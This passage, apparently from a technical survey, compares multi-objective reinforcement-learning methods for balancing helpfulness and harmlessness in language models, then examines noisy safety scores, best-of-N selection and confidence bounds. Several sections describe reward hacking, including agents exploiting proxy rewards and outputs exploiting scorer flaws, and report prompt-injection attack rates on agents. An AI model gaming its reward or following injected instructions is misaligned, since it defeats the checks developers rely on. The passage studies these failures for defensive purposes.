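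| Output | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | Sum before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.46 | −1.32 | +0.14 |
| B | +0.47 | −0.33 | +0.14 |
| C | −0.53 | +0.99 | +0.46 |
| D | +0.13 | −0.66 | −0.53 |
| E | −1.53 | +1.32 | −0.21 |

Under GDPO, A and B still get almost the same push, with A ahead by about 0.01. Within one group, GDPO still takes a weighted sum of the rewards, weighting each by one over its spread. Both spreads are close to 3 here, so the weights are nearly equal. If these five answers were the whole batch, the rescaled advantages would be 0.43 for A, 0.40 for B and 1.35 for C, much like GRPO's.

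The small size of these sums would matter more in a batch with many other prompts. Their spread is only 0.34, compared with 2 when two rewards agree perfectly. GDPO therefore updates the policy less on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

GDPO learns nothing from two equally weighted rewards that are exact opposites. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first two of three outputs pass one check and only the third passes the other. Each output's two advantages cancel exactly, although the paper says GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. The same happens in any group of two incomparable outputs, such as A and C, because one gets advantages of +1 and −1 and the other gets −1 and +1.

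GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the paper's experiments. Over five training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on a test of tool use from 30.2% to 32.8%. Another experiment rewarded a model for solving maths problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, the original model was right 29.8% of the time, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%, while GRPO's accuracy fell to 23.1%. None of these experiments included a safety reward.

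### GD²PO

Answer A is far above average on one objective and far below on the other, but its sum of +0.14 makes it look roughly average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, argue that such an output gives the policy no clear direction. Their method, GD²PO, starts from GDPO's separate advantages and drops every output that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. It then multiplies the prompt's update by the fraction of outputs that remain, on the grounds that an update supported by fewer outputs is less reliable.

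Each of the five cleaning-products answers has one positive and one negative advantage, so GD²PO drops them all and makes no update. This avoids reinforcing A, but the policy doesn't learn that C is safe or that B is better than D.

A softer version of the filter keeps an output if enough of its advantage survives the cancellation:

|sum of the advantages| / sum of their absolute values > τ

This ratio is 0.05 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.30 for C, 0.66 for D and 0.07 for E. With τ at 0.8, the value used in the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments, the filter again drops all five. At 0.5, the value that did best in a test on tool calls, the filter keeps only D, and the update makes D less likely.

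The sign filter can hide a dominance relation but can't reverse one. Suppose x dominates y. If y is above average on both objectives, so is x, and x has the higher sum. If x is below average on both, so is y, and y has the lower sum. If the filter drops only one of the two, the dropped one gets zero and the one it keeps is either an above-average x or a below-average y, so x still ranks higher.

Liu and colleagues tested GD²PO with one reward model for usefulness and one for harmlessness. They trained on prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and averaged the two scores over three sets of test prompts:

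| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, sign filter | GD²PO, softer filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.81 | 5.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.43 | 5.60 | 5.70 | 5.67 |

Both objectives contributed to Qwen's gain. But the same reward models scored the outputs in training and in testing, and an average doesn't show how many answers were harmful. For Llama, filtering made no visible difference on the safety-related test prompts, where it mattered most. Llama's harmlessness score on those prompts was 6.89 with the sign filter and 6.90 with GRPO.

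The filter may also discard a lot of data in safety training. Liu and colleagues tracked the share of outputs whose advantages had conflicting signs. On tool calls, the timing of these conflicts varied by model, and for some models they faded quickly. Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training.

### GPDPO

*GPDPO* raises two objections to this filter. One is that the decision to drop an output depends on which other outputs the policy happened to sample. In the example, GD²PO drops B because its harmlessness of 5 is below the group's average of 6. If the group had contained J, the answer at (4, 3), instead of C, both averages would have been 4.8. B would then have been above average on both objectives, and GD²PO would have kept it.

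The other objection is that an output can conflict with the group's average and still be clearly better or worse than another output. GPDPO therefore keeps GD²PO's update and adds a second loss for dominance pairs. It uses every pair in which one output dominates the other and the filter dropped at least one of them. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[u(winner) − u(loser)])

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and u(y) measures how much more likely output y has become since the policy sampled it, by averaging the log probability ratio over the output's tokens. Both values of u start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. If the filter kept one of the two outputs, the pair loss treats that output's probability as fixed and adjusts only the other's. GPDPO averages the loss over all pairs in the batch and multiplies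 it by a small number λ. The main experiments set both β and λ to 0.1.

The only preference pair among the five answers is B over D. At run time, this comparison only removes D from the choice, but in training it teaches the policy to favour B over D. GPDPO gives A no training signal, and it never pairs incomparable outputs, whereas MINT can.

A dominance pair can still have an unsafe winner. Suppose the policy had sampled an answer at (9, 1) instead of D. GD²PO would again drop all five outputs, and the only dominance pair would be A over the new answer. The policy would then learn to favour A over that answer, although A fails the safety threshold.

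### GPDPO on tool calls

*GPDPO* trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B to call software tools, with four outputs per prompt. One setting used two rewards, one for the correctness of the tool call and one for longer reasoning, up to 512 words. The other setting added a reward for following the required format, and neither setting included a reward for safety.

To test how much the filter depends on the group, the researchers held a set of outputs from Qwen3-1.7B fixed and enlarged the group from 4 to 64. The filter's decision changed for 16.19% of the outputs with two rewards and 27.09% with three. When they kept the group at 4 but replaced the other outputs in it, the decision changed 9.15% of the time with two rewards and 15.92% with three. At a group size of 64, replacing the other outputs still changed the decision 5.43% and 6.09% of the time.

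They also checked the outputs the filter dropped over 200 training steps. With two rewards, 88.42% of these outputs dominated or lost to at least one of the three others in their group, and with three rewards, 86.67% did. About half of those lost to others without dominating any, so the policy could have learned from them what to avoid. Many of the dropped outputs were correct, with 23.22% matching the reference tool calls exactly under two rewards and 27.33% under three.

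However, many of the comparisons carried little information about quality. In the two-reward GPDPO run with Qwen3-1.7B, 56% of the dominance pairs tied on correctness and differed only in length, so the output with more reasoning won.

The main test was accuracy on the 597 questions of API-Bank, a benchmark for tool use:

| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.47% | 60.97% | 62.48% | 64.99% |
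| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.80% | 61.14% | 62.48% | 63.32% |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.82% | 65.49% | 64.66% | 66.00% |
| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.15% | 62.31% | 63.32% | 65.33% |

GPDPO came first every time, but it beat the best competing method by just 15, 5, 3 and 7 questions. Each figure comes from a single evaluation of one selected training run. When Liu and colleagues ran similar tool-call tests five times for GD²PO, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points. Most of GPDPO's leads could therefore be due to chance.

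A comparison of variants gives some support for ordering pairs by dominance. When the researchers ordered pairs by total score instead, accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B with two rewards fell from 64.99% to 61.81%, slightly below GD²PO. Requiring the winner to be better on both rewards gave 63.48%. If these differences are real, extra pairs help only when the rewards don't conflict over which output is better. It is unclear whether the same would hold for helpfulness and harmlessness.

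### The covariance law

Even if an update raises the combined score, it can lower one of the rewards. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a condition for when this happens. They consider an idealised update that applies the earlier KL-penalty formula in small steps: each output's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(ηs), where s is the combined score and η is the step size. For any reward r,

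change in the average of r = η × Cov(r, s) + terms of order η²

The covariance, Cov(r, s), is positive if outputs with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on r. For a small enough step, a reward rises if its covariance with the combined score is positive and falls if it is negative. With several prompts, the law uses the average of their covariances. Lu and Jiang extend the result to GRPO's clipped updates under some further conditions.

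Suppose the policy is equally likely to give each of the five answers. Helpfulness has a variance of 9.04, harmlessness has a variance of 9.2, and their covariance is −8.6. The covariance of helpfulness with the total is 9.04 − 8.6 = 0.44, and that of harmlessness is 9.2 − 8.6 = 0.6, so both averages rise at first. With η at 0.1, average helpfulness rises from 4.6 to 4.64 and average harmlessness from 6 to 6.06. But the probability of A, the most harmful answer, also rises, from 20% to 20.7%. A developer watching only the two averages would see improvement and miss this change.

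Small changes to the weights would undo even this. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, helpfulness rises only if

9.04w − 8.6(1 − w) > 0

which means w must be above about 0.488. The same calculation for harmlessness requires w to be below about 0.517. Outside this narrow range, one objective improves at the other's expense.

The covariances also change as the policy changes. If the idealised update continues with equal weights, C eventually displaces the other answers. Average helpfulness first rises to about 4.71, then falls towards C's score of 3. Lu and Jiang observed a similar reversal in practice when they trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On some models, every existing method they tried failed to improve all three, and with several, accuracy quickly fell as answers became shorter and clearer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve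 on all three under the same training procedures, so the rewards alone can't explain the failures.

Their remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, monitors the covariances during training and adjusts the weights to keep them positive. This can't work when the policy is already on the frontier, because no weights can then improve both averages. For example, a policy that gives only A and C, half the time each, is on the frontier. Its helpfulness rises only if w is above 7/13, and its harmlessness rises only if w is below 7/13.

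Rewards can still conflict when their covariance is near zero. With only two possible outputs, the covariance of two rewards is p(1 − p) times the product of the score gaps between the outputs on each reward, where p is the probability of one output. The covariance therefore approaches zero when the policy gives one output nearly all the time, even if that output is the harmful one.

The law applies to any reward, including one that is 1 when an answer passes the safety threshold and 0 when it fails. With equal weights, this reward has a covariance of 0.24 with the total, so the share of safe answers rises at first. It rises because D loses more probability than A gains. If the helpfulness weight is above about 0.556, the share falls instead. For judging safety, this covariance is more useful than the one for average harmlessness.

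### Corrections for correlated and saturated rewards

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change the last step of GRPO. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the rewards, so a reward measured on a large scale can dominate the spread. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the sum, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

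advantage = (total − average total) / √(sum of all correlations)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. For the five answers, helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.94, and the formula multiplies every GRPO advantage by about 3. The factor is this large mostly because each score has a spread of about 3. If both scores were divided by 3 beforehand, the formula would leave GRPO's advantages almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that within a group, the correction changes the size of the reward-driven update but not its direction, so it can make some prompts count more than others but can't separate A from B.

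Two other methods shift weight away from objectives that the policy has nearly mastered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each reward's weight in GDPO by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range. With γ at 0, the method is ordinary GDPO. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, instead weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. They point out that once nearly all outputs score well on a reward, the remaining differences may be noise, and GDPO magnifies them by dividing by a tiny spread.

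Here are the advantages if the five answers make up the whole batch, with γ at 1 and SAW applied to GRPO:

| Output | CorrGRPO | Saturation weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.18 | +1.25 | +1.17 |
| B | +1.18 | +0.57 | +0.56 |
| C | +4.15 | +0.51 | +0.65 |
| D | −4.74 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| E | −1.78 | −1.42 | −1.35 |

Both saturation methods reinforce answer A most strongly. Average harmlessness is 6 out of 10 and average helpfulness is only 4.6, so both methods treat harmlessness as closer to saturation and reduce its weight.

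A more realistic batch would be worse. Most prompts are like the soup recipe, so a batch might average 9.5 on harmlessness and 6 on helpfulness. The saturation weights would then be 0.05 and 0.4, and harmlessness would count for an eighth as much as helpfulness. On the cleaning-products prompt, the update would push A up and C down. Wang and colleagues derive the exact point at which such a reversal happens. Suppose an output's weighted advantage on the more saturated reward is χ times the size of its disadvantage on the other, with χ above 1. If the two rewards have b₁ and b₂ of their ranges left to gain, with b₁ smaller than b₂, the output's advantage turns negative when γ exceeds

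ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁)

For C in the original batch, χ is 1.86, b₁ is 0.4 and b₂ is 0.54, which gives about 2.07.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SAW, doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep what it has mastered. That may be acceptable for the rewards they tested. In maths training with extra rewards for length, or for length and format, SAW scored higher than GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run. Its gains on tool calls were smaller, between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. But a high average harmlessness score can hide the few prompts where harm is likely, so a developer who uses either method should exempt the safety reward.

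Another weakness of SAW is that its weights depend on each reward's zero point, which can be arbitrary for learned rewards. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would cut that reward's share of the weight from 44% to 30%. He et al. measure scores from their lowest possible value, or from the lowest in the batch if the range is unknown. Using the batch's lowest score removes the effect of the shift but makes the weights depend on a single output.

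CorrGRPO is the only one of the three whose tests included security. Hu and colleagues trained agents in AgentDojo, an environment where text returned by a tool may contain an attacker's instructions. One reward was for completing the user's task and the other was for not carrying out the attacker's. On a separate benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 36.2% of the time before training, 13.5% after GRPO and 6.2% after CorrGRPO. On Agent Security Bench, also separate from the training environment, the same model's success rate on tasks without attacks fell from 64.8% to 30.0% after GRPO, but only to 59.8% after CorrGRPO.

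In AgentDojo itself, however, attacks succeeded slightly more often after CorrGRPO than after GRPO for two of the three models (1.54% against 0%, and 1.28% against 0.26%). With 390 attacked cases, the differences are six and four cases. Both methods used a security reward that directly recorded whether the attack succeeded. Hu and colleagues warn that their correction doesn't repair a badly chosen reward.

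### Paying for helpfulness only above the threshold

None of these methods knows which answers fail the safety threshold. A developer can build the threshold into the rewards by paying for helpfulness only when harmlessness is at least 5. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of conditional reward in *GDPO*, and it changes the GRPO advantages as follows:

| Output | Helpfulness paid | Harmlessness | Total | GRPO advantage |
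|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.44 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | +0.80 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | +1.04 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.95 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 | +0.55 |

The update now makes both unsafe answers less likely and all three safe ones more likely. More generally, every safe output dominates every unsafe one under the new rewards, because it is more harmless and its helpfulness reward is at least as high. GRPO and GDPO will therefore rank safe outputs above unsafe ones in any group, whatever the positive weights, and GPDPO can no longer favor an unsafe output over a safe one. This holds only if helpfulness scores can't be negative. If they can, the developer would have to give unsafe outputs the lowest possible score instead of 0.

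*GDPO* tested the idea on maths. With an ordinary length reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B learned to give shorter answers but became less accurate, and reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A harmlessness condition might similarly reduce helpfulness, but they didn't test one.

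The conditional reward still doesn't guarantee a safe target, because GRPO compares outputs only with others in the same group. If the policy samples only A and D, their totals are 2 and 4, so D gets an advantage of +1 despite failing the threshold. A developer can prevent this by setting any positive advantage to zero when the output fails the threshold.

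## Outputs whose scores overstate their safety

Rewarding helpfulness only above the safety threshold protects training only if the harmlessness scores are right. Real scores contain errors, and any rule that favours high scores also favours outputs whose scores are too high by mistake. An output can then pass the threshold, or even look best, without being a safe target. This problem differs from that of answer A, whose scores correctly show that it is unsafe, and from that of pooled comparisons, which can reverse the order of a pair even when the raters make no mistakes.

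### The highest of 16 scores

Suppose a model gives 16 equally harmless answers. Each score is the answer's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1. The answer with the highest score is then the one with the largest error.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the winner by its quantile u, the share of all possible scores that it exceeds. The winner of N samples has quantile u with density Nuᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. Its expected error for 16 answers is therefore

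∫₀¹ Φ⁻¹(u) × 16u¹⁵ du ≈ 1.77

where Φ⁻¹(u) is the error at quantile u. The top score overstates its answer's harmlessness by about 1.8 on average, so 16 answers with a true harmlessness of 4 would usually include one that passes a threshold of 5. The overstatement is about 1.0 for four samples, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

If the answers really differ in harmlessness, part of the top score's lead over the average is real. Suppose the true values also have a spread of 1. The highest of 16 scores then exceeds the average by about 2.5, but half of that is error, so picking the top-scoring answer still improves harmlessness by about 1.25.

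### Overestimates on the frontier

Finding the Pareto frontier also selects for positive errors, because they make an output harder to dominate. If the scores of the 16 equal answers have independent errors on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 3.4 of the answers will appear undominated on average. By the earlier calculation, the answer with the kth highest helpfulness score appears undominated with probability 1/k, and its harmlessness error is then the largest of k errors. Multiplying the expected value of that error by 1/k, summing over the 16 answers and dividing by 3.4 gives an average overstatement of about 0.8 on each objective.

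*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) describes the same effect in a noisy simulation. Scoring a solution from the apparent frontier many times produced a spread of scores, and the frontier consisted of the luckiest scores from such spreads. At higher noise levels, rescoring the chosen solutions did not reproduce the frontier.

Scoring errors can also change how two outputs compare. B's true scores are one point higher than D's on each objective. With a standard error of 1 on every score, B appears to dominate D 58% of the time, the two appear incomparable 36%, and D appears to dominate B 6%.

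Scoring the chosen output again removes the bias if the second error is independent of the first. The second score is right on average because it wasn't used to choose the output. The developer has to discard the first score, since averaging the two would leave half the overstatement, about 0.9. Rescoring all 16 answers and picking a new winner would reintroduce the bias. Running the same reward model again usually returns the same number, so an independent score requires new raters or a model trained on different data.

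A developer can also reduce the noise before choosing. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a method that scores candidates repeatedly, treating each score as a true mean plus a random error. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard error, which cuts the overstatement for 16 equal answers from 1.8 to 0.9.

### A missing objective

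Accurate scores can still mislead if they leave out something that matters. Suppose a developer adds honesty as a third objective, and B scores 4 on it while D scores 9. B no longer dominates D, as with the brevity score earlier, although the original scores were correct.

A best output is especially vulnerable to a new objective, because it stops being best if even one rival scores higher on that objective. Suppose G, the earlier answer at (9, 10), earned its scores partly by citing a safety guideline that doesn't exist. Its honesty score is therefore 2, while C's is 10. G is no longer best, and with equal weights C beats it by 22 to 21. G is still undominated, since no other answer matches both of its first two scores.

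### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much damage an incomplete objective can do under sustained optimisation. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and their utility is continuous and rises with each one. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising indefinitely. An AI system maximises a proxy for that utility, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

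If the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce an ignored attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This may not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable.

The main theorem covers the worse case. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility to that level or below if two conditions hold:

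- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every incomplete proxy.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the first two, no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the first two, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20, and ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout,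 from 2 to 14.1, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would not see utility fall.

The theorem assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely, whereas best-of-16 sampling selects once from 16 outputs. It also assumes that attributes compete for a fixed resource, which honesty and helpfulness need not do. The theorem is therefore a reason to be wary of incomplete objectives, but it can't be used to estimate how much a particular assistant would lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: keeping the ignored attributes fixed, and letting people revise the proxy regularly.

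Later work shows that a proxy can fail badly even when it omits nothing. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. It then returns to a starting state, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and a round trip takes 100 steps, so the agent's true reward averages 0.19 per step. A designer who likes the stepping stone because it leads to the goal might give it a reward of 1 instead of −1. Staying there forever then earns 1 per step, while making the trip earns 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Similarly, an agent trained on human comparisons to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stopped at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

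*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way to find missing objectives. The designer lists the task's objectives, asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until the answers are fundamental. For a navigation system, "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". The designer then picks measurable stand-ins for each fundamental objective. Shi and Knox warn that an agent can game these stand-ins, and suggest using several different ones. The method still misses any objective that nobody thinks of.

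### Searching more samples

Some outputs score well because they exploit a flaw in the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling can return only what the model could already produce, so the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many samples are drawn. If one answer in 1,000 exploits the scorer and outscores everything else, the chance of returning such an answer rises from 1.6% with 16 samples to 40% with 512.

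In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 samples per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and checked whether the answer a reward model scored highest was correct. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted the network's prediction error from each answer's score.

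| Test | Reward model, highest accuracy at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | With the penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell on all three tests. The penalty largely prevented this on GSM8K, the maths test whose training questions supplied the typical answers. The reward model was a poor guide on the other two tests, where ignoring it and picking the most typical answer worked better than combining the two.

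Accuracy doesn't always fall as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove that if true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the expected quality of the top-scoring output never falls when the errors are normally distributed, but eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen output when very large errors are common enough. They also examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one of these, picking the top-scoring answer of 32 was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than taking a single sample. None of the tasks measured safety.

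Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are larger for bad outputs, which is plausible when a reward model has seen few examples of a type of harm. Suppose 90% of answers have a true harmlessness of 6 and a standard error of 1, while the other 10% are harmful, with a true harmlessness of 3 and a standard error of 3. Only 6% of answers that score above 7 are harmful, but 65% of those that score above 9 are. A developer who tested the scorer on moderately high scores would find it reliable and miss the problem that appears when more samples produce higher scores.

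### A robot experiment with a safety score

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, scored safety and task progress separately. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The system weighted the two scores equally and chose the sequence with the highest sum. The researchers deliberately gave the simulator one of three errors: noisy object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times under each condition.

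| | One candidate | 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 75 candidates, faulty simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Violated a safety constraint | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, more candidates still helped a little, but the errors removed most of the safety gain. In some groups of tasks, violations increased. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, they rose from 10% at 30 candidates to 18% at 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, but the pattern in this group held when they ran more episodes.

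They also tried a version of the threshold rule that kept only candidates with no predicted violation and chose the one with the most task progress. With noisy positions, it chose an action that actually violated a constraint in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions that the first count leaves out because none of the five candidates looked safe. But such mistakes also rose with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, although the number of decisions barely changed. A threshold on the predicted score can't remove these actions because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

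Choosing randomly among the high-scoring candidates helped modestly, cutting violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm responded too weakly. Refitting the weights was less reliable. When positions were noisy, refitting set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### Training on an overstated score

Training can amplify the same errors. Suppose a fixed reward model overrates one of two equally good outputs by 3 points. In the idealised update described earlier, with a step size of 0.1, the overrated output's probability relative to the other's grows about 20-fold after ten steps and about 400-fold after twenty. The error compounds because the reward model repeats it at every step.

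A KL penalty limits the effect. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the ratio settles at e³, or about 20, and with β = 0.5, at about 400. The same limit applies to an output that deserves the extra 3 points, so a stronger penalty also reduces real improvements.

### Testing the lower bound

A safe target should pass the threshold even after an allowance for error. A developer can compute a lower confidence bound,

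lower bound = score − 1.645 × standard error

and require this bound, not the score, to reach 5. If the errors are normal and average zero, the bound exceeds the true value only 5% of the time. With a standard error of 1, C passes at 7.36 and E at 8.36, but B fails at 3.36. The rule of choosing the most helpful passing answer now picks C instead of B. In training, the developer would set a positive advantage to zero for any output whose bound falls below 5.

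The extra protection means rejecting many good outputs:

| True harmlessness | Chance that the score passes | Chance that the lower bound passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 84% | 26% |
| 7 | 98% | 64% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 91% |

Collecting more ratings lets some of these outputs pass. With nine independent ratings, an answer with a true harmlessness of 6 passes 91% of the time instead of 26%. But if B's true harmlessness is exactly 5, it passes only 5% of the time, however many ratings the developer collects. If B does meet the requirement, choosing C instead gives the user an answer three points less helpful than necessary.

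Testing many outputs weakens the guarantee. If 16 answers all fall just short of the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. One remedy is to choose an answer first, collect an independent score for it alone, and test that score. Another is to divide the 5% among the 16 tests, which means subtracting 2.73 standard errors instead of 1.645. C would still pass, at 6.27. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a similar correction when it tests several configurations of a language model, to limit the total chance of certifying an unsafe one.

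### Dominance between intervals

Dominance can allow for error too. If each score has an interval extending 1.645 standard errors on either side, one output dominates another only when the lower end of its interval is at least as high as the upper end of the other's on every objective. With a standard error of 1, this requires a lead of 3.29 points on each objective. G at (9, 10) still dominates D at (5, 4), but it no longer dominates B at (6, 5), because it leads by only three points on helpfulness. B no longer dominates D either, so when the interval-based filter is applied to the original five answers, it keeps them all.

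This test is stricter than necessary. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.41, so a lead of 2.33 on each objective is enough to claim dominance with at most a 5% chance of error. G again dominates B under this threshold. B's one-point lead over D would be enough only if each score were the average of at least six ratings.

Keeping more outputs makes sense when a mistake would discard a good one, but the final rule then has to choose among more outputs. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) averages over the frontiers consistent with the noisy scores instead of using a yes-or-no test. In its experiments, averaging found better and more varied solutions than relying on the observed frontier.

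### High-confidence constraints

A bound on one output doesn't establish how a trained policy will behave. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, place the requirement on the training algorithm instead:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the policy it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. They tested their algorithm on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. Their algorithm never did so in 200 trials, but it needed three to six months of data before it could safely improve on the original policy.

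Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this framework to language models:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy for helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on harm, as measured by a cost model.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost on the test prompts.
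4. Return the policy if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For example, suppose the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1. With 100 test prompts, the 95% upper bound is +0.07 and the policy fails. With 400, the bound is −0.02 and the same policy passes.

The guarantee has two weaknesses as a test of safety. First, it limits only average cost, so the even mixture of A and C could pass with enough test prompts. Second, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, which don't determine its zero point. A bound below zero therefore doesn't by itself mean the answers are harmless.

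Bounding the share of answers that fail the threshold avoids the averaging problem. *C-SafeGen* uses the binomial distribution as one way to compute its bounds on safety risk. If a developer checks 300 independent answers and finds no failures, the binomial 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a failure.

### Unmeasured harms and biased scorers

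A confidence bound allows for random error in what the developer measures, so it can't cover a harm that nobody measures. Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't address behaviours the user never considered. In the running example, no bound on harmlessness would reveal that G's guideline doesn't exist unless the harmlessness raters had checked.

The lower bound also doesn't correct for bias that raters share. More ratings make the biased score look more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose raters add 3 points to any answer with a calm, confident tone. An answer with a true harmlessness of 4 then averages 7. With 100 such raters, the standard error falls to about 0.1 and the lower bound rises to 6.84, so the unsafe answer passes easily.

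If a developer knows that the bias is at most b, they can also subtract b from the lower bound. With b at 2, C's bound would be 5.36 and it would still pass, but with b at 3 it would fail. Estimating b requires evidence from outside the scorer, such as expert reviews or reports of actual injuries. The developer should collect this evidence for the outputs most likely to be selected, because a scorer can be badly wrong about its highest-scoring outputs even if it is accurate on typical ones.
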